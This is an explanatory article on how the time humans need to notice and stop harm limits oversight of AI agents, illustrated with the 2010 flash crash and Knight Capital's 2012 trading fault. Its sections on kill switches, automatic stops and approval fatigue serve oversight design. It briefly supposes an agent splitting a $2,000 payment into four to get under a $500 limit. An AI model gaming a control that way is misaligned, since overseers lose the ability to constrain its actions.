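# Human-Speed Response Assumptions in AI Oversight and Incident Handling

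## What it means to assume a human-speed response

Many safeguards for artificial intelligence depend on people stepping in when something goes wrong. A reviewer may refuse to approve an action, an engineer may shut a system down, or a judge may order a company to stop. These interventions take time, often hours or weeks, and work only if most of the damage has yet to happen. The human-speed response assumption is the premise, often unstated, that people will have enough time to notice a problem, think about it and intervene before the harm occurs.

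Drivers rely on the same premise whenever they follow another car. They expect to have enough road left to stop when they see brake lights ahead, and they usually do. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) described a case in which the car may hit a wall before the driver can react and brake. He argued that people may likewise be able to understand and correct an automatic machine in principle, but only long after the correction could have helped.

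The same problem arises in guidance on AI incidents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is guidance from the US standards, signals-intelligence and civilian cybersecurity agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI, and agents are AI models that carry out tasks by using software tools. The guidance has five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Companies shut down unwanted activity in the response stage, after detecting it. That order is sensible, but it helps only if the agent hasn't finished the damage by then. The agencies put technical controls first, in the preparation stage, so their plan doesn't rely only on people acting quickly.

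### Five steps and a deadline

Someone has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and do it. Then the measure has to take effect. The response delay, D, is the time from the first harmful act to the moment the countermeasure works:

D = notice + understand + decide + act + take effect

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use a similar sequence that ends with the intervention. They point out that the steps can overlap, since a precautionary shutdown needn't wait for a full explanation, and that D is then shorter than the sum of the steps. Taking effect deserves its own step because harm can continue long after someone intervenes. For example, a company that cancels a stolen password may still have to wait for the thief's open sessions to expire.

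The decision window, W, is the time after the first harmful act in which an intervention can still prevent a given harm. An intervention prevents that harm only if D, counted from the same act, is shorter than W. One event can have several windows, because it can cause several harms. In a kitchen fire, the window for saving the pan is a few seconds and the window for saving the house is several minutes.

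Nuclear regulators made this comparison long before AI agents existed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has to judge whether plant staff could carry out safety steps by hand during a fire. The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) defines "available time" as the period from the cue for an action to the bad consequences of not taking it. That period must cover a diagnosis time, which includes the decision, and an implementation time, which includes walking to the equipment and checking that the action worked. The NRC starts the clock at the cue rather than at the first harmful act, so a slow alarm reduces the available time instead of lengthening the response, but the result of the comparison is the same.

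The NRC also distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. If a crew succeeds within the available time once in three attempts, the action is feasible. It is reliable only if different crews can repeatedly complete it in time under varying conditions. D is therefore a range rather than a single number. If a security team needs 40 minutes on a good day and 90 on a bad one, and the window is an hour, its response is feasible but too unreliable to depend on.

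### How harm grows while people respond

In the simplest case, harm accumulates at a constant rate r, so total harm is r × D. A faulty billing program that overcharges customers by $1,000 a minute has taken $60,000 after an hour and $120,000 after two. A team that responds in half the time halves the loss.

Harm that spreads behaves very differently. If it doubles every T, one unit of harm becomes 2^(D/T) units by the time the response takes effect. Take an invented attack that starts with one compromised machine and doubles every 30 minutes. After 3 hours it has doubled six times and holds 64 machines. After 6 hours it has doubled twelve times and holds 4,096. Suppose the six hours went like this:

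| Step | Time it takes | Time since the first machine fell | Compromised machines by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 2 h | 2 h | 16 |
| Understand | 1 h 30 min | 3 h 30 min | 128 |
| Decide | 1 h | 4 h 30 min | 512 |
| Act | 30 min | 5 h | 1,024 |
| Take effect | 1 h | 6 h | 4,096 |

Three quarters of the machines are lost in the last hour, after someone has taken the right action. A team that did every step in half the time would have lost 64 machines.

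The same formula gives the window, W = T × log₂(L), where L is the number of machines the company can tolerate losing. For 1,000 machines, the window is just under five hours. Tolerating ten times as many losses adds only about 100 minutes. The doubling time matters far more. If the attack doubled every 3 minutes, the window for 1,000 machines would shrink to about half an hour and would close an hour and a half before the team in the table noticed anything.

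Both models describe only the early part of an incident, when stopping the harm prevents the most damage. Real curves flatten later, because an attack runs out of machines and a billing program runs out of customers.

### Who or what does the stopping

"Human in the loop" is used loosely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses it for any arrangement in which people take part in a system's operation, including by labeling data. For questions of timing, a narrower sense is more useful, in which the system waits for a person's approval before it acts. The person deliberates before the harm can start, so a slow review is expensive and frustrating but doesn't by itself let the harm through. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and may interrupt. Harm can start before the person responds, so D must be shorter than W.

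These labels can also cover very different roles. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, lists seven positions a person might occupy, from setting the goal to investigating afterwards, each with different information and a different delay. A user who approves an agent's overall plan can't catch a wrong detail in one of the commands that carry it out.

A kill switch lets a person halt a system immediately. The European Union's AI Act requires something like this for high-risk systems, whose overseers must be able to interrupt them through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". But a kill switch shortens only the last two steps, because somebody still has to notice the problem, understand it and decide what to do. In the hypothetical attack, a perfect kill switch would save an hour and a half but leave 512 machines compromised.

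An automatic stop is a halt that people set up in advance and that triggers without a new human decision. If one triggered as soon as the sixteenth machine fell, it would end the same attack at two hours, before the team had begun to investigate. Stock exchanges use automatic stops called circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move beyond a set limit, and they added many more after the flash crash of 2010. In nuclear power, the NRC's *Item B-17*, a 1978 issue, concerned a time criterion for operator actions, which would help determine when a plant needed automatic equipment instead. In some reactors of the period, staff had to switch over the emergency cooling by hand after a pipe broke, and the time they had depended on the size of the break.

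Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that a shutdown triggered by particular events requires someone to foresee and specify those events in advance, which is often impossible for agents working in unfamiliar situations. They also note that any close oversight limits an agent's ability to work on its own, which is the reason for using one. A company that makes its agent wait for approval at every step gains safety but loses most of the speed it wanted from the agent.

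### Whether anyone can undo it

Speed matters less when people can undo a program's actions. If a program makes ten thousand wrong edits in a second to a document with a complete version history, it does little harm, because someone can still restore the earlier copy a week later. But if a program emails a patient's records to a stranger, no later response can fix that, even if the program took all afternoon to write the email.

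An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can undo without unacceptable sacrifice. The window for intervening closes when the action completes, even if the harm is felt much later. Wiener described action so "fast and irrevocable" that people lack the information to intervene before it is over, and concluded that they had better be quite sure beforehand that they have given the machine the purpose they want.

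Lasting harm also depends on how much of the damage can be reversed. If a share q is permanent, the lasting harm in the invented attack is q × 2^(D/T). Good backups that cut q from 10% to 1% reduce the lasting harm tenfold. To get the same result through speed alone, the team would have to respond about 100 minutes sooner.

Gardhouse and colleagues observe, though, that a rollback needs a clearly defined safe state to return to, and an agent that has moved money or published data may have left none. Undoing damage also takes time. *AIR* (2026) describes a system that detects incidents caused by AI agents, contains them and repairs the damage automatically. Its checks took a small fraction of the agent's running time, but containment and repair typically took about as long as the agent's own work. Sienicki and Sienicki write that once people or other systems have acted on harmful outputs,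 a shutdown may prevent further damage but leave the earlier consequences in place.

### Three ways to be too late

The term "machine speed" covers two problems. The simpler one is that each action happens too fast for a person to stop it. A program that sends a payment in a millisecond has finished before anyone can read the screen, so a more attentive person wouldn't help. Only controls that act before the payment leaves can help, such as an approval step, a spending limit, or an automatic stop.

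In the other case, each action is slow enough to follow, but there are too many of them. If 200 agents each ask for approval once every five minutes, a single reviewer gets 2,400 requests an hour and has a second and a half for each. A reviewer who reads every request properly will fall behind even at much lower volumes. If 120 requests arrive each hour and the reviewer can read 60, the backlog after an eight-hour day is 480 requests, which would take another eight hours to clear. Meanwhile, the agents either sit idle or carry on without approval and get further ahead of the reviewer. The reviewer may instead stop reading the requests, which removes the delay but also the scrutiny, so the human oversight is only nominal. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must keep approving an agent's requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

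A response can also fail because nobody is watching. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner had half a year to act, and one walk through the warehouse would have revealed the problem. A faster way to stop the line would have made no difference, because nobody noticed that it needed stopping.

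As a rough test, a failure was due to machine speed if even a competent, alert person with the right information, watching from the first harmful act, could not have stopped the harm in time. Otherwise, it was a failure of attention or organisation. The distinction matters for the July 2026 breach, one of that year's incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic, because the two kinds of failure need different fixes.

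One weakness of the test is that few people stay alert where machines do most of the work. Mitchell and colleagues revive the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument, which she called the "ironies of automation", that the more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise and the less ready they are when they have to step in. Some apparent inattention is therefore a predictable effect of automating the job. It is still a different problem from machine speed, because better alarms, rotating shifts and practice can reduce it without making anyone's reflexes faster.

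### What an overseer needs

Giving a person a stop button does little by itself to ensure control. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that reviewers have real control only if they can see good enough evidence, have enough time to weigh it, are allowed to intervene, and can change what happens next. Without these conditions, approval is largely a formality. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) develop such conditions in more detail, in a framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar.

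On the information side, they ask whether signs of trouble reach the overseer, whether the overseer notices them, and whether the overseer interprets them correctly. A perfect log of an attack fails the first test if it arrives the next morning. On the action side, they ask whether the overseer has permission to intervene, the skill to do it, and the willingness to take the blame for a false alarm, and whether an intervention is available that addresses the risk. Timing affects all of these conditions, because a late signal uses up the time available to intervene even if the overseer makes no mistakes.

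The worked example is a hospital where AI software looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist meets every condition if they see the scan as well as the software's result, have the minutes needed to study it, and can change the report before anyone treats the patient. Without that time, seeing the scan and being able to change the report are of little use.

Gaube and colleagues also separate this real-time oversight from slower kinds, in which developers or compliance officers study results over days or weeks and then retrain the system or suspend its use. A review on Friday is too late for a patient whose scan the software misread on Monday, but it may still protect next month's patients. Slow oversight therefore suits recurring errors that are not disastrous individually, but it doesn't protect against an error that is disastrous the first time it happens.

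They doubt that real-time oversight is feasible for systems in which many AI agents interact, and suggest that such systems may need containment built in before deployment. Where people remain the safeguard, it makes sense to time them, because an approval button on the screen doesn't show that they can respond effectively. The NRC wants staff to be timed performing the manual actions, for real as far as possible. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring whether overseers of AI agents detect the problem, how long they take, how well they intervene and whether the system recovers.

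## The flash crash of 2010 and automatic trading halts

The flash crash was a sudden fall in US share prices on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. No economic news explained either movement. The fall in the most important product ended when an exchange's software automatically paused trading for five seconds. Writers on military AI have since adapted the name to "flash war", meaning a conflict that automated weapons escalate before leaders can step in.

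### Thirteen minutes of selling

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Investors use it to bet on the index, or to protect themselves against a fall, without trading the shares of all 500 companies. One contract was worth about $55,000 that day. E-minis traded only on one electronic exchange, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME).

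The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, investigated the crash. Most of the timeline below comes from their staff's final report. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report at length, and *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, in the trade publication FOW, summarises it. The figure for the Dow's low point comes from Senate testimony by the SEC's chair, Schapiro (2010).

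| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| By 2:30 p.m. | The Dow is down about 2.5% amid worries about European debt. Waiting orders to buy E-minis have shrunk from $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion. |
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth $4.1 billion. |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders, who bought some of those contracts, sell about 2,000. The E-mini falls about 3%. |
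| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7%. |
| 2:45:28 | Waiting orders to buy are down to $58 million. CME's software pauses E-mini trading. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and soon starts to rise. |
| 2:47 | The Dow reaches its low, 9.16% below the previous day's close. |
| 2:51 | The fund company's program stops selling, six minutes into the recovery. |
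| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its level before the drop. |

The fund company, which press reports identified as Waddell & Reed, wanted to protect shares it already owned. Its program was designed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or how quickly the sale went. The sale took about 20 minutes. The company had made one at least as large within the previous year, but staff did part of it by hand and it took five hours.

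Trading volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. High-frequency traders use software to buy and sell within fractions of a second, and they rarely hold much for long. If they pass one contract among themselves ten times, they add ten contracts to the volume though none of them means to keep it, and a program set to sell 9% of volume sells almost one more. The program therefore sold faster as these traders tried harder to sell what they had bought.

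Only part of the crash was too fast for people to respond to. The program ran for nine minutes before the steep fall began, and anyone at the fund company who was watching the price could have slowed the program during the next few minutes. They could also have set a minimum price for it beforehand. But nobody could have followed the last 15 seconds before the pause, let alone decided how to respond.

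The crisis in shares was slower and messier. Traders who profit from small gaps between futures and share prices were buying cheap E-minis and selling shares, so share prices fell too. Many trading firms' own automatic stops switched off their software. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would later cancel the trades, and whether there had been some catastrophe they hadn't heard about. Some firms went back to trading by hand and could keep up with only a few stocks.

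With so few buyers left, prices became absurd. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) cites figures showing that Accenture's shares fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. Trades at a penny came from "stub quotes", offers that dealers never expect anyone to accept and post only because a rule obliges them to quote a price at all times. The SEC noted that even Procter & Gamble, one of the 30 companies in the Dow, fell by about 36%.

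Automatic stops helped in one market that afternoon and did harm in another. CME's pause held back every E-mini trader and let them all return together. The firms' private stops took buyers out of the market while the selling went on. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in shares whose prices moved too quickly, but orders could go to other exchanges. CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) records a disagreement over whether this steadied prices or made them less stable.

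### Why five seconds could be enough

CME's pause, known as Stop Logic, is designed to interrupt chain reactions of stop-loss sales. Many investors leave stop-loss orders with an exchange, instructing it to sell if the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down to the next investor's level, triggering another sale. The software pauses trading when the waiting stop-loss orders would move the E-mini by more than six index points, or roughly half a percent.

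During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. CME then reopened the market as it does at the start of each day, with an auction that sets one starting price from all the orders that have built up.

The pause lasted five seconds, a third of the time in which the E-mini had just lost 1.7%. During the pause, high-frequency traders couldn't trade contracts back and forth, and a buyer could place an order without the price moving before it arrived. The regulators concluded that a pause gives people time to reconsider and software time to reset. In five seconds, mostly software must have responded, along with a few people who were already at their keyboards. The gap between buyers' and sellers' prices quickly returned to normal, according to the futures industry association FIA.

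It's hard to be sure that the pause caused the recovery, because we can't observe what would have happened without it. Aldrich and colleagues found another possible cause. As prices fell, reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 reached the market later and later. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labelled as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have come back because they could now tell old prices from new ones. The labelling began shortly after the pause, so the pause may have been necessary for the recovery but not sufficient. Aldrich and colleagues call this part of their work preliminary, and the pause remains the simpler explanation. The same mechanism had also paused E-mini trading several times during the 2008 financial crisis, under similar conditions.

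### Cancelled trades and a long investigation

After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds, all at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. An investor whose stop-loss order had sold a $40 share for a penny got the share back, but one who had sold it for $20 did not.

Cancelling trades reduced the lasting damage, but the prospect of cancellation may have deepened the crash. Suppose a firm buys a $40 share for $15 and immediately sells it for $25. If the exchange cancels the purchase but lets the sale stand, the firm owes a share it doesn't have. Firms told regulators that they had worried about this kind of mismatch when deciding whether to keep trading. The exchanges adopted clearer cancellation rules that September.

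Explaining the crash took far longer than undoing its worst trades. The regulators' staff published preliminary findings after 12 days and their final report on 30 September, 147 days after the crash, according to the dates in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Although trades took microseconds, the staff had to collect records in different formats from many firms and exchanges and then check them. CME could not have paused the market in time if it had first needed to understand the crash.

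People still disagree about the cause. Many blamed high-frequency traders, and Kirilenko and colleagues tested that idea using records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, sorted by account. They identified 16 extremely active accounts that bought and sold all day while holding little at any one time, and measured second by second how those accounts' holdings changed as the price changed. The relationship was the same during the crash as on the three days before it.

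This doesn't exonerate the high-frequency traders. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they were not going to absorb a sale of 75,000, and Kirilenko and colleagues confirm that they quickly sold about 2,000 shortly before the pause. Their software seems to have behaved as it did every day, but in that day's market this made things worse. Anyone checking the software for a malfunction would have found no reason to switch it off.

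In 2015 US authorities named a new suspect, London trader Navinder Singh Sarao. They accused Sarao of spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders. The CFTC (2015) alleged that Sarao's software had kept large fake sell orders in the E-mini market for over two hours before the crash, adding close to $200 million of downward pressure. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud the following year and, in a settlement with the CFTC (2016), admitted manipulating the E-mini's price on 6 May. A judge eventually imposed a year of home detention after prosecutors praised Sarao's help in catching other cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

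The guilty plea establishes that Sarao manipulated the market that day, but not that he caused the crash. Aldrich and colleagues think it highly unlikely that he did. His fake orders were several price levels away from where trading took place, and the researchers found that such distant orders had almost no effect on later prices. In their simulation, a large, clumsy sale in a nervous market produced a crash, much as the regulators had described. They concede that other traders' software might have reacted to the fake orders in ways nobody can now check. On the available evidence, the fund company's sale looks like the better explanation, but Stop Logic would have worked the same way in either case.

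### New limits and how they performed

US exchanges already had a market-wide circuit breaker in 2010, but it halted trading only if the Dow fell at least 10%, slightly more than it fell in the flash crash. Even a 10% fall wouldn't have triggered a halt, because that threshold stopped applying at 2:30 p.m., before the crash.

The current version of the US market-wide circuit breaker dates from April 2013 and tracks the S&P 500. If the index falls 7% below the previous day's close, all US share trading stops for 15 minutes. Trading stops for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%, and for the rest of the day if it reaches 20%. The first two limits apply only until 3:25 p.m. On 6 May 2010 the S&P 500 was down more than 8% at its lowest, so this rule would have halted the market.

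Exchanges also wanted to stop individual shares from trading at a penny. From June 2010 they paused trading in an S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. But a bad trade had to happen before it could trigger the pause. In 2013 the exchanges began replacing this rule with price bands, which block the bad trade itself. For most large companies the band extends 5% above and below the average price over the past five minutes. If a share has averaged $40, nobody can sell it below $38 or buy it above $42. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

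None of these rules checks whether a trading firm's own software works properly. The single-share pauses were already in place in 2012, when a faulty program at Knight Capital ran for 45 minutes.

The price bands worked poorly on the morning of 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower after a slump in China. SEC staff later counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds, most of them in exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares and themselves trade like a share. Dealers need to know what a fund's holdings are worth to price it. Some of the holdings were paused or not yet open, so dealers couldn't price the funds and pulled back from trading them. The funds' prices then fell further, and more pauses followed. Some funds traded far below the value of the shares they owned. The S&P 500 fell a little over 5%, not enough to trigger a market-wide halt. The exchanges later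 changed how they reopen a share after a pause.

The market-wide halt was finally tested in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. The S&P 500 reached the 7% limit on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, and each time trading stopped for 15 minutes and then resumed. The halts didn't reverse the falls the way the 2010 pause seemed to, and on 16 March the index closed 12% down. But in 2020 investors had a good reason to sell, because the pandemic was bad for business, and a halt couldn't change that. A halt can give people time to read the news and find buyers, and an exchange working group that studied the four days concluded that the halts had worked as intended.

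In April 2025 markets fell steeply again after the US government announced large new tariffs. The S&P 500 lost about 5% on 3 April and 6% on 4 April without triggering a halt, because the rule measures each day's fall from the previous day's close. The following Monday, Japanese exchanges briefly paused trading in stock index futures. In New York, a false report that the tariffs would be delayed sent shares sharply up and then down within minutes. The market-wide halt responds only to falls, so it would not have interrupted the rise.

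### Rushing for the exit

The main objection to circuit breakers is that they may cause the panic they are meant to stop. An investor who wants to sell, and knows that trading will stop at a 7% fall, has a reason to sell at 5%. If enough investors do this, their selling pushes the price down to the limit. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing show in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* that the prospect of a trading halt can push prices down even if every investor is rational. In their model, optimistic investors borrow money to buy more shares than pessimistic ones. They can tolerate the debt as long as they can sell some shares whenever the price drops. Take an optimist with $100 of savings and $100 of debt, who owns $200 of shares. After a 7% fall the shares are worth $186, and a further fall of 46% would wipe out the savings. The optimist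 would normally sell long before that, but during a halt they can't sell and don't know what the price will be when trading resumes.

In the model, the optimists cut their debt before the halt by selling to the pessimists, who buy only if the price is low enough. Because everyone expects this, the price is lower and more volatile well before it reaches the limit, so the circuit breaker makes a halt more likely.

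In January 2016, China began halting trading for 15 minutes when its main share index fell 5% and closing the market for the day when it fell 7%. The index hit both limits on the first day. Three days later, it fell 5% within 15 minutes of opening. When trading resumed after the halt, its loss reached 7% in less than three minutes. Regulators suspended the scheme that night, after four trading days.

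China's investors were also reacting to bad economic news and a falling currency, so the magnet effect may not have been the only cause. Evidence from other markets is mixed. A 2003 paper by David Cho and co-authors found that prices on Taiwan's stock exchange accelerated clearly toward the upper daily limit but only weakly toward the lower one. The working group on the March 2020 halts saw little sign of a rush to sell before the 7% limit.

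Defenders of circuit breakers can fairly reply that China's was badly designed. Its limits were only two percentage points apart, so anyone still in the market after the first halt had good reason to fear being unable to sell for the rest of the day. The US limits are six and seven points apart, and the first two halts are short. A pause of only five seconds gives traders even less reason to sell early. The model also assumes a market that otherwise works smoothly, where a halt has little to fix, but on 6 May 2010 buyers had almost disappeared. The magnet effect is a good argument against long halts and closely spaced limits, but a much weaker one against brief pauses.

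### What AI agents have in common with a stock market

Trading halts work partly because trades pass through exchanges that can pause them. All E-mini trading passed through one exchange, CME, so one pause stopped all of it. Shares trade in many places, so regulators had to make the exchanges stop together. A company that runs AI agents on its own servers can, like CME, pause every copy at once. Once people have downloaded a model and run it on their own computers, there is no central point from which to pause every copy. A bank or website can still refuse an agent's requests, but the agent may be able to go elsewhere, as orders did when the New York Stock Exchange slowed down.

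Markets also have a convenient warning signal. A share price is a single public number, and anyone can measure a 7% fall without knowing its cause. Some of what agents do is just as easy to count, such as payments, deleted files or messages sent per minute. A limit on these could stop a runaway agent before anyone understood what had gone wrong. But as Gardhouse and colleagues pointed out, someone has to specify the trigger in advance, and this difficulty matters more when the harm depends on what an action means. An email that leaks a trade secret looks much like any other, and an agent may send only one, so a limit on messages per minute could miss it.

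Price bands may be a better model for AI agents than market-wide halts, because they block one unacceptable action and let the rest continue. A company could reject any payment above $500 while its agent carries on with other work. As with traders, the limit may change the agent's behaviour. An agent trying to pay a $2,000 bill might split it into four payments, so the company would also need to limit the total.

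The exchanges could cancel trades in 2010 because buyers and sellers didn't exchange shares and money until three days after a trade. Companies can give some agent actions a similar delay, for instance by holding payments overnight or keeping deleted files for a month. A delay can't help once an agent has published a secret.

Pausing a market is also fairly safe. Investors may be anxious for 15 minutes, but they still have their shares when trading resumes, and the exchange has a tested procedure for reopening. An agent halted halfway through moving a hospital's patient records might leave some in the old system and some in the new, and doctors might be unable to find them. For an agent that makes payments inside one company's accounts, a halt could work nearly as well as it does on an exchange. A halt would be much less useful against copies of an agent that run on many people's computers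 and act across the open internet.

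## Knight Capital's 45 minutes in 2012

On 1 August 2012, a software fault at Knight Capital, a trading firm in New Jersey, caused about 45 minutes of unintended trading that cost the firm more than $460 million. Knight accounted for roughly a tenth of all trading in US shares, much of it for brokers that serve ordinary investors. Market-wide halts did not stop the trading, because they trigger when the whole market falls, and Knight's orders sent some shares up and others down. Knight's staff saw within minutes that something was wrong, but the faulty program kept trading while they looked for the cause.

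### An old program on the eighth server

The fullest account is the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings. The trouble started in SMARS, the software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, SMARS might send five orders for 200 each, and it was supposed to stop once it had bought 1,000.

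That summer Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) program for small investors, which began on 1 August. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted how many shares Power Peg had traded, and nobody tested Power Peg afterwards. Without the count, Power Peg would keep sending orders after the customer's order was filled. The new code also reused the software flag that had once switched Power Peg on, which was safe only on servers where the new code had replaced the old.

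Knight began copying the new code onto its eight SMARS servers on 27 July, a few at a time. A technician missed one of them. Knight didn't require anyone to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

The first warning came at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when some early orders triggered an automatic email that named SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight's system sent 97 such emails to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

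After the opening, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, Power Peg turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 trades per order. (The law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* reports 4 million orders, but the SEC's document uses that figure for completed trades and gives the number of orders only as "millions.") Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

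### How the staff responded

Knight never published a minute-by-minute account, but reporters reported some of the times. *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*, by Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, reports how far NYSE trading rose above its recent average. The time of the exchange's phone call comes from a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012).

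| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:01 a.m. | Knight's system sends the first of 97 warning emails. |
| 9:30 | The market opens. Senior Knight staff see unexpected positions piling up. |
| 9:32–9:33 | Trading on the NYSE is already more than double its recent average. |
| About 9:35 | NYSE officials phone Knight about strange price swings in dozens of stocks. |
| 9:58 | NYSE trading peaks at about six times its recent average, then falls sharply. |
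| 10:15 | Trading is close to normal again. |

The unwanted shares appeared in an account that Knight used for several kinds of leftover trades, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the shares had come from. The monitoring tool, PMON, raised no alarms and didn't display the account's limit, so whoever was watching had to remember it. PMON also fell behind when trading was heavy, and its reports that morning were inaccurate.

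Knight left the problem mainly to its technology team, which tried to find the fault while SMARS was still connected to the market. The staff looked through eight sets of software before they found it, according to Bloomberg News' *Knight trading loss linked to dormant software*. At some point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, a reasonable first guess when a system breaks on the day of an update. But the old Power Peg code was still on those servers, and once the new code was gone, further customer orders triggered it there too.

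Accounts differ on who stopped the trading. Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012) reports that Knight disabled the program by 10:15. The Wall Street Journal's sources said the NYSE phoned Knight several times and then decided to shut it off. Both may be true, since Knight could have been working on its own fix when the exchange acted.

### What each minute cost

Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $10 million a minute. *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (Popper, 2012) gave the same rate the day after. If the loss had grown steadily, stopping at 9:35, when the exchange called, would have limited it to about $50 million. Discussing the problem for ten minutes before stopping would have added another $100 million.

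Knight's losses grew unevenly. NYSE trading was only 12% above average in the first minute, so the early losses were probably smaller than the average of $10 million a minute, and those just before ten o'clock larger. An early stop would then have saved even more than an estimate based on that average. Knight's own orders pushed up the prices of many stocks, and it took the loss when it later sold them for less, not at the moment of each trade.

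Knight had recently survived smaller accidents, including a $35.4 million loss in May 2012, when a fault at the Nasdaq exchange disrupted Facebook's first day of trading. At $10 million a minute, the fault in SMARS would have caused the same loss in about three and a half minutes. One person could easily disconnect a program in that time, but a group would have trouble agreeing on a diagnosis.

Nobody reacting to the trades could therefore have prevented the first few million dollars of losses, since even an alert person with the right information would have needed some seconds to respond. The remaining losses were an organisational failure. Knight had an hour and a half to act on the warning emails, and a second technician checking the servers might have caught the mistake days earlier.

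### Stopping before understanding

A firm with a fault like this can look for the cause while the system runs, or stop the system first. If the system keeps running, losses from the fault grow until the firm finds and fixes it. Stopping the system ends those losses, but the firm loses business while it investigates. Stopping first is cheaper whenever a minute of downtime costs less than a minute of the fault.

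Knight's revenue in the previous quarter was $289 million, or about $4.6 million per trading day. Closing for a full day would have cost it less in revenue than it lost in half a minute of the fault. A closure might have annoyed customers, but several of them stopped sending it orders after the accident anyway.

Investigation is also easier when the system is off. With the system stopped, the staff could have removed the new code, sent a test order, seen it go wrong and put the code back without losing any money. In the live system, the same experiment triggered real trades. Meanwhile, the positions kept growing and PMON fell further behind, so the evidence kept changing as the staff tried to interpret it. Stopping wouldn't have lost them the most useful clue, because the 97 emails were already in their inboxes, though nobody used those to diagnose the fault after the opening either.

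It's less clear why the staff didn't stop SMARS sooner. Knight had no written procedure for incidents like this one, and the SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without such guidance, waiting can keep looking reasonable. An engineer who expects to find the cause in five minutes weighs a shutdown against only five more minutes of losses, and can make the same comparison again when those five minutes have passed.

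### Checks before an order leaves

US regulators had already required something better. The SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, and firms had to comply with its main provisions from July 2011. It applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), their controls must be reasonably designed to reject:

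- orders that would take a customer or the firm itself over a credit or capital limit set in advance
- orders that look wrong because of their price or size, whether singly or over a short period, or because they seem to be duplicates

These checks happen before the order reaches the market. The rule also requires that the firm's surveillance staff receive immediate reports of completed trades, but those reports can't replace the automatic checks.

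Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, counting shares bought and shares sold short together. By the end, Knight held about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, more than 3,000 times the limit. At that morning's average pace, the account would have passed $2 million in under a second. Even at a hundredth of that pace, it would have taken less than a minute and a half. But Knight hadn't connected the limit or PMON to SMARS, the software that sent orders, so SMARS kept trading. Knight lost about 7 cents on each dollar of its final positions. At that rate, stopping orders at $2 million would have limited the loss to roughly $140,000.

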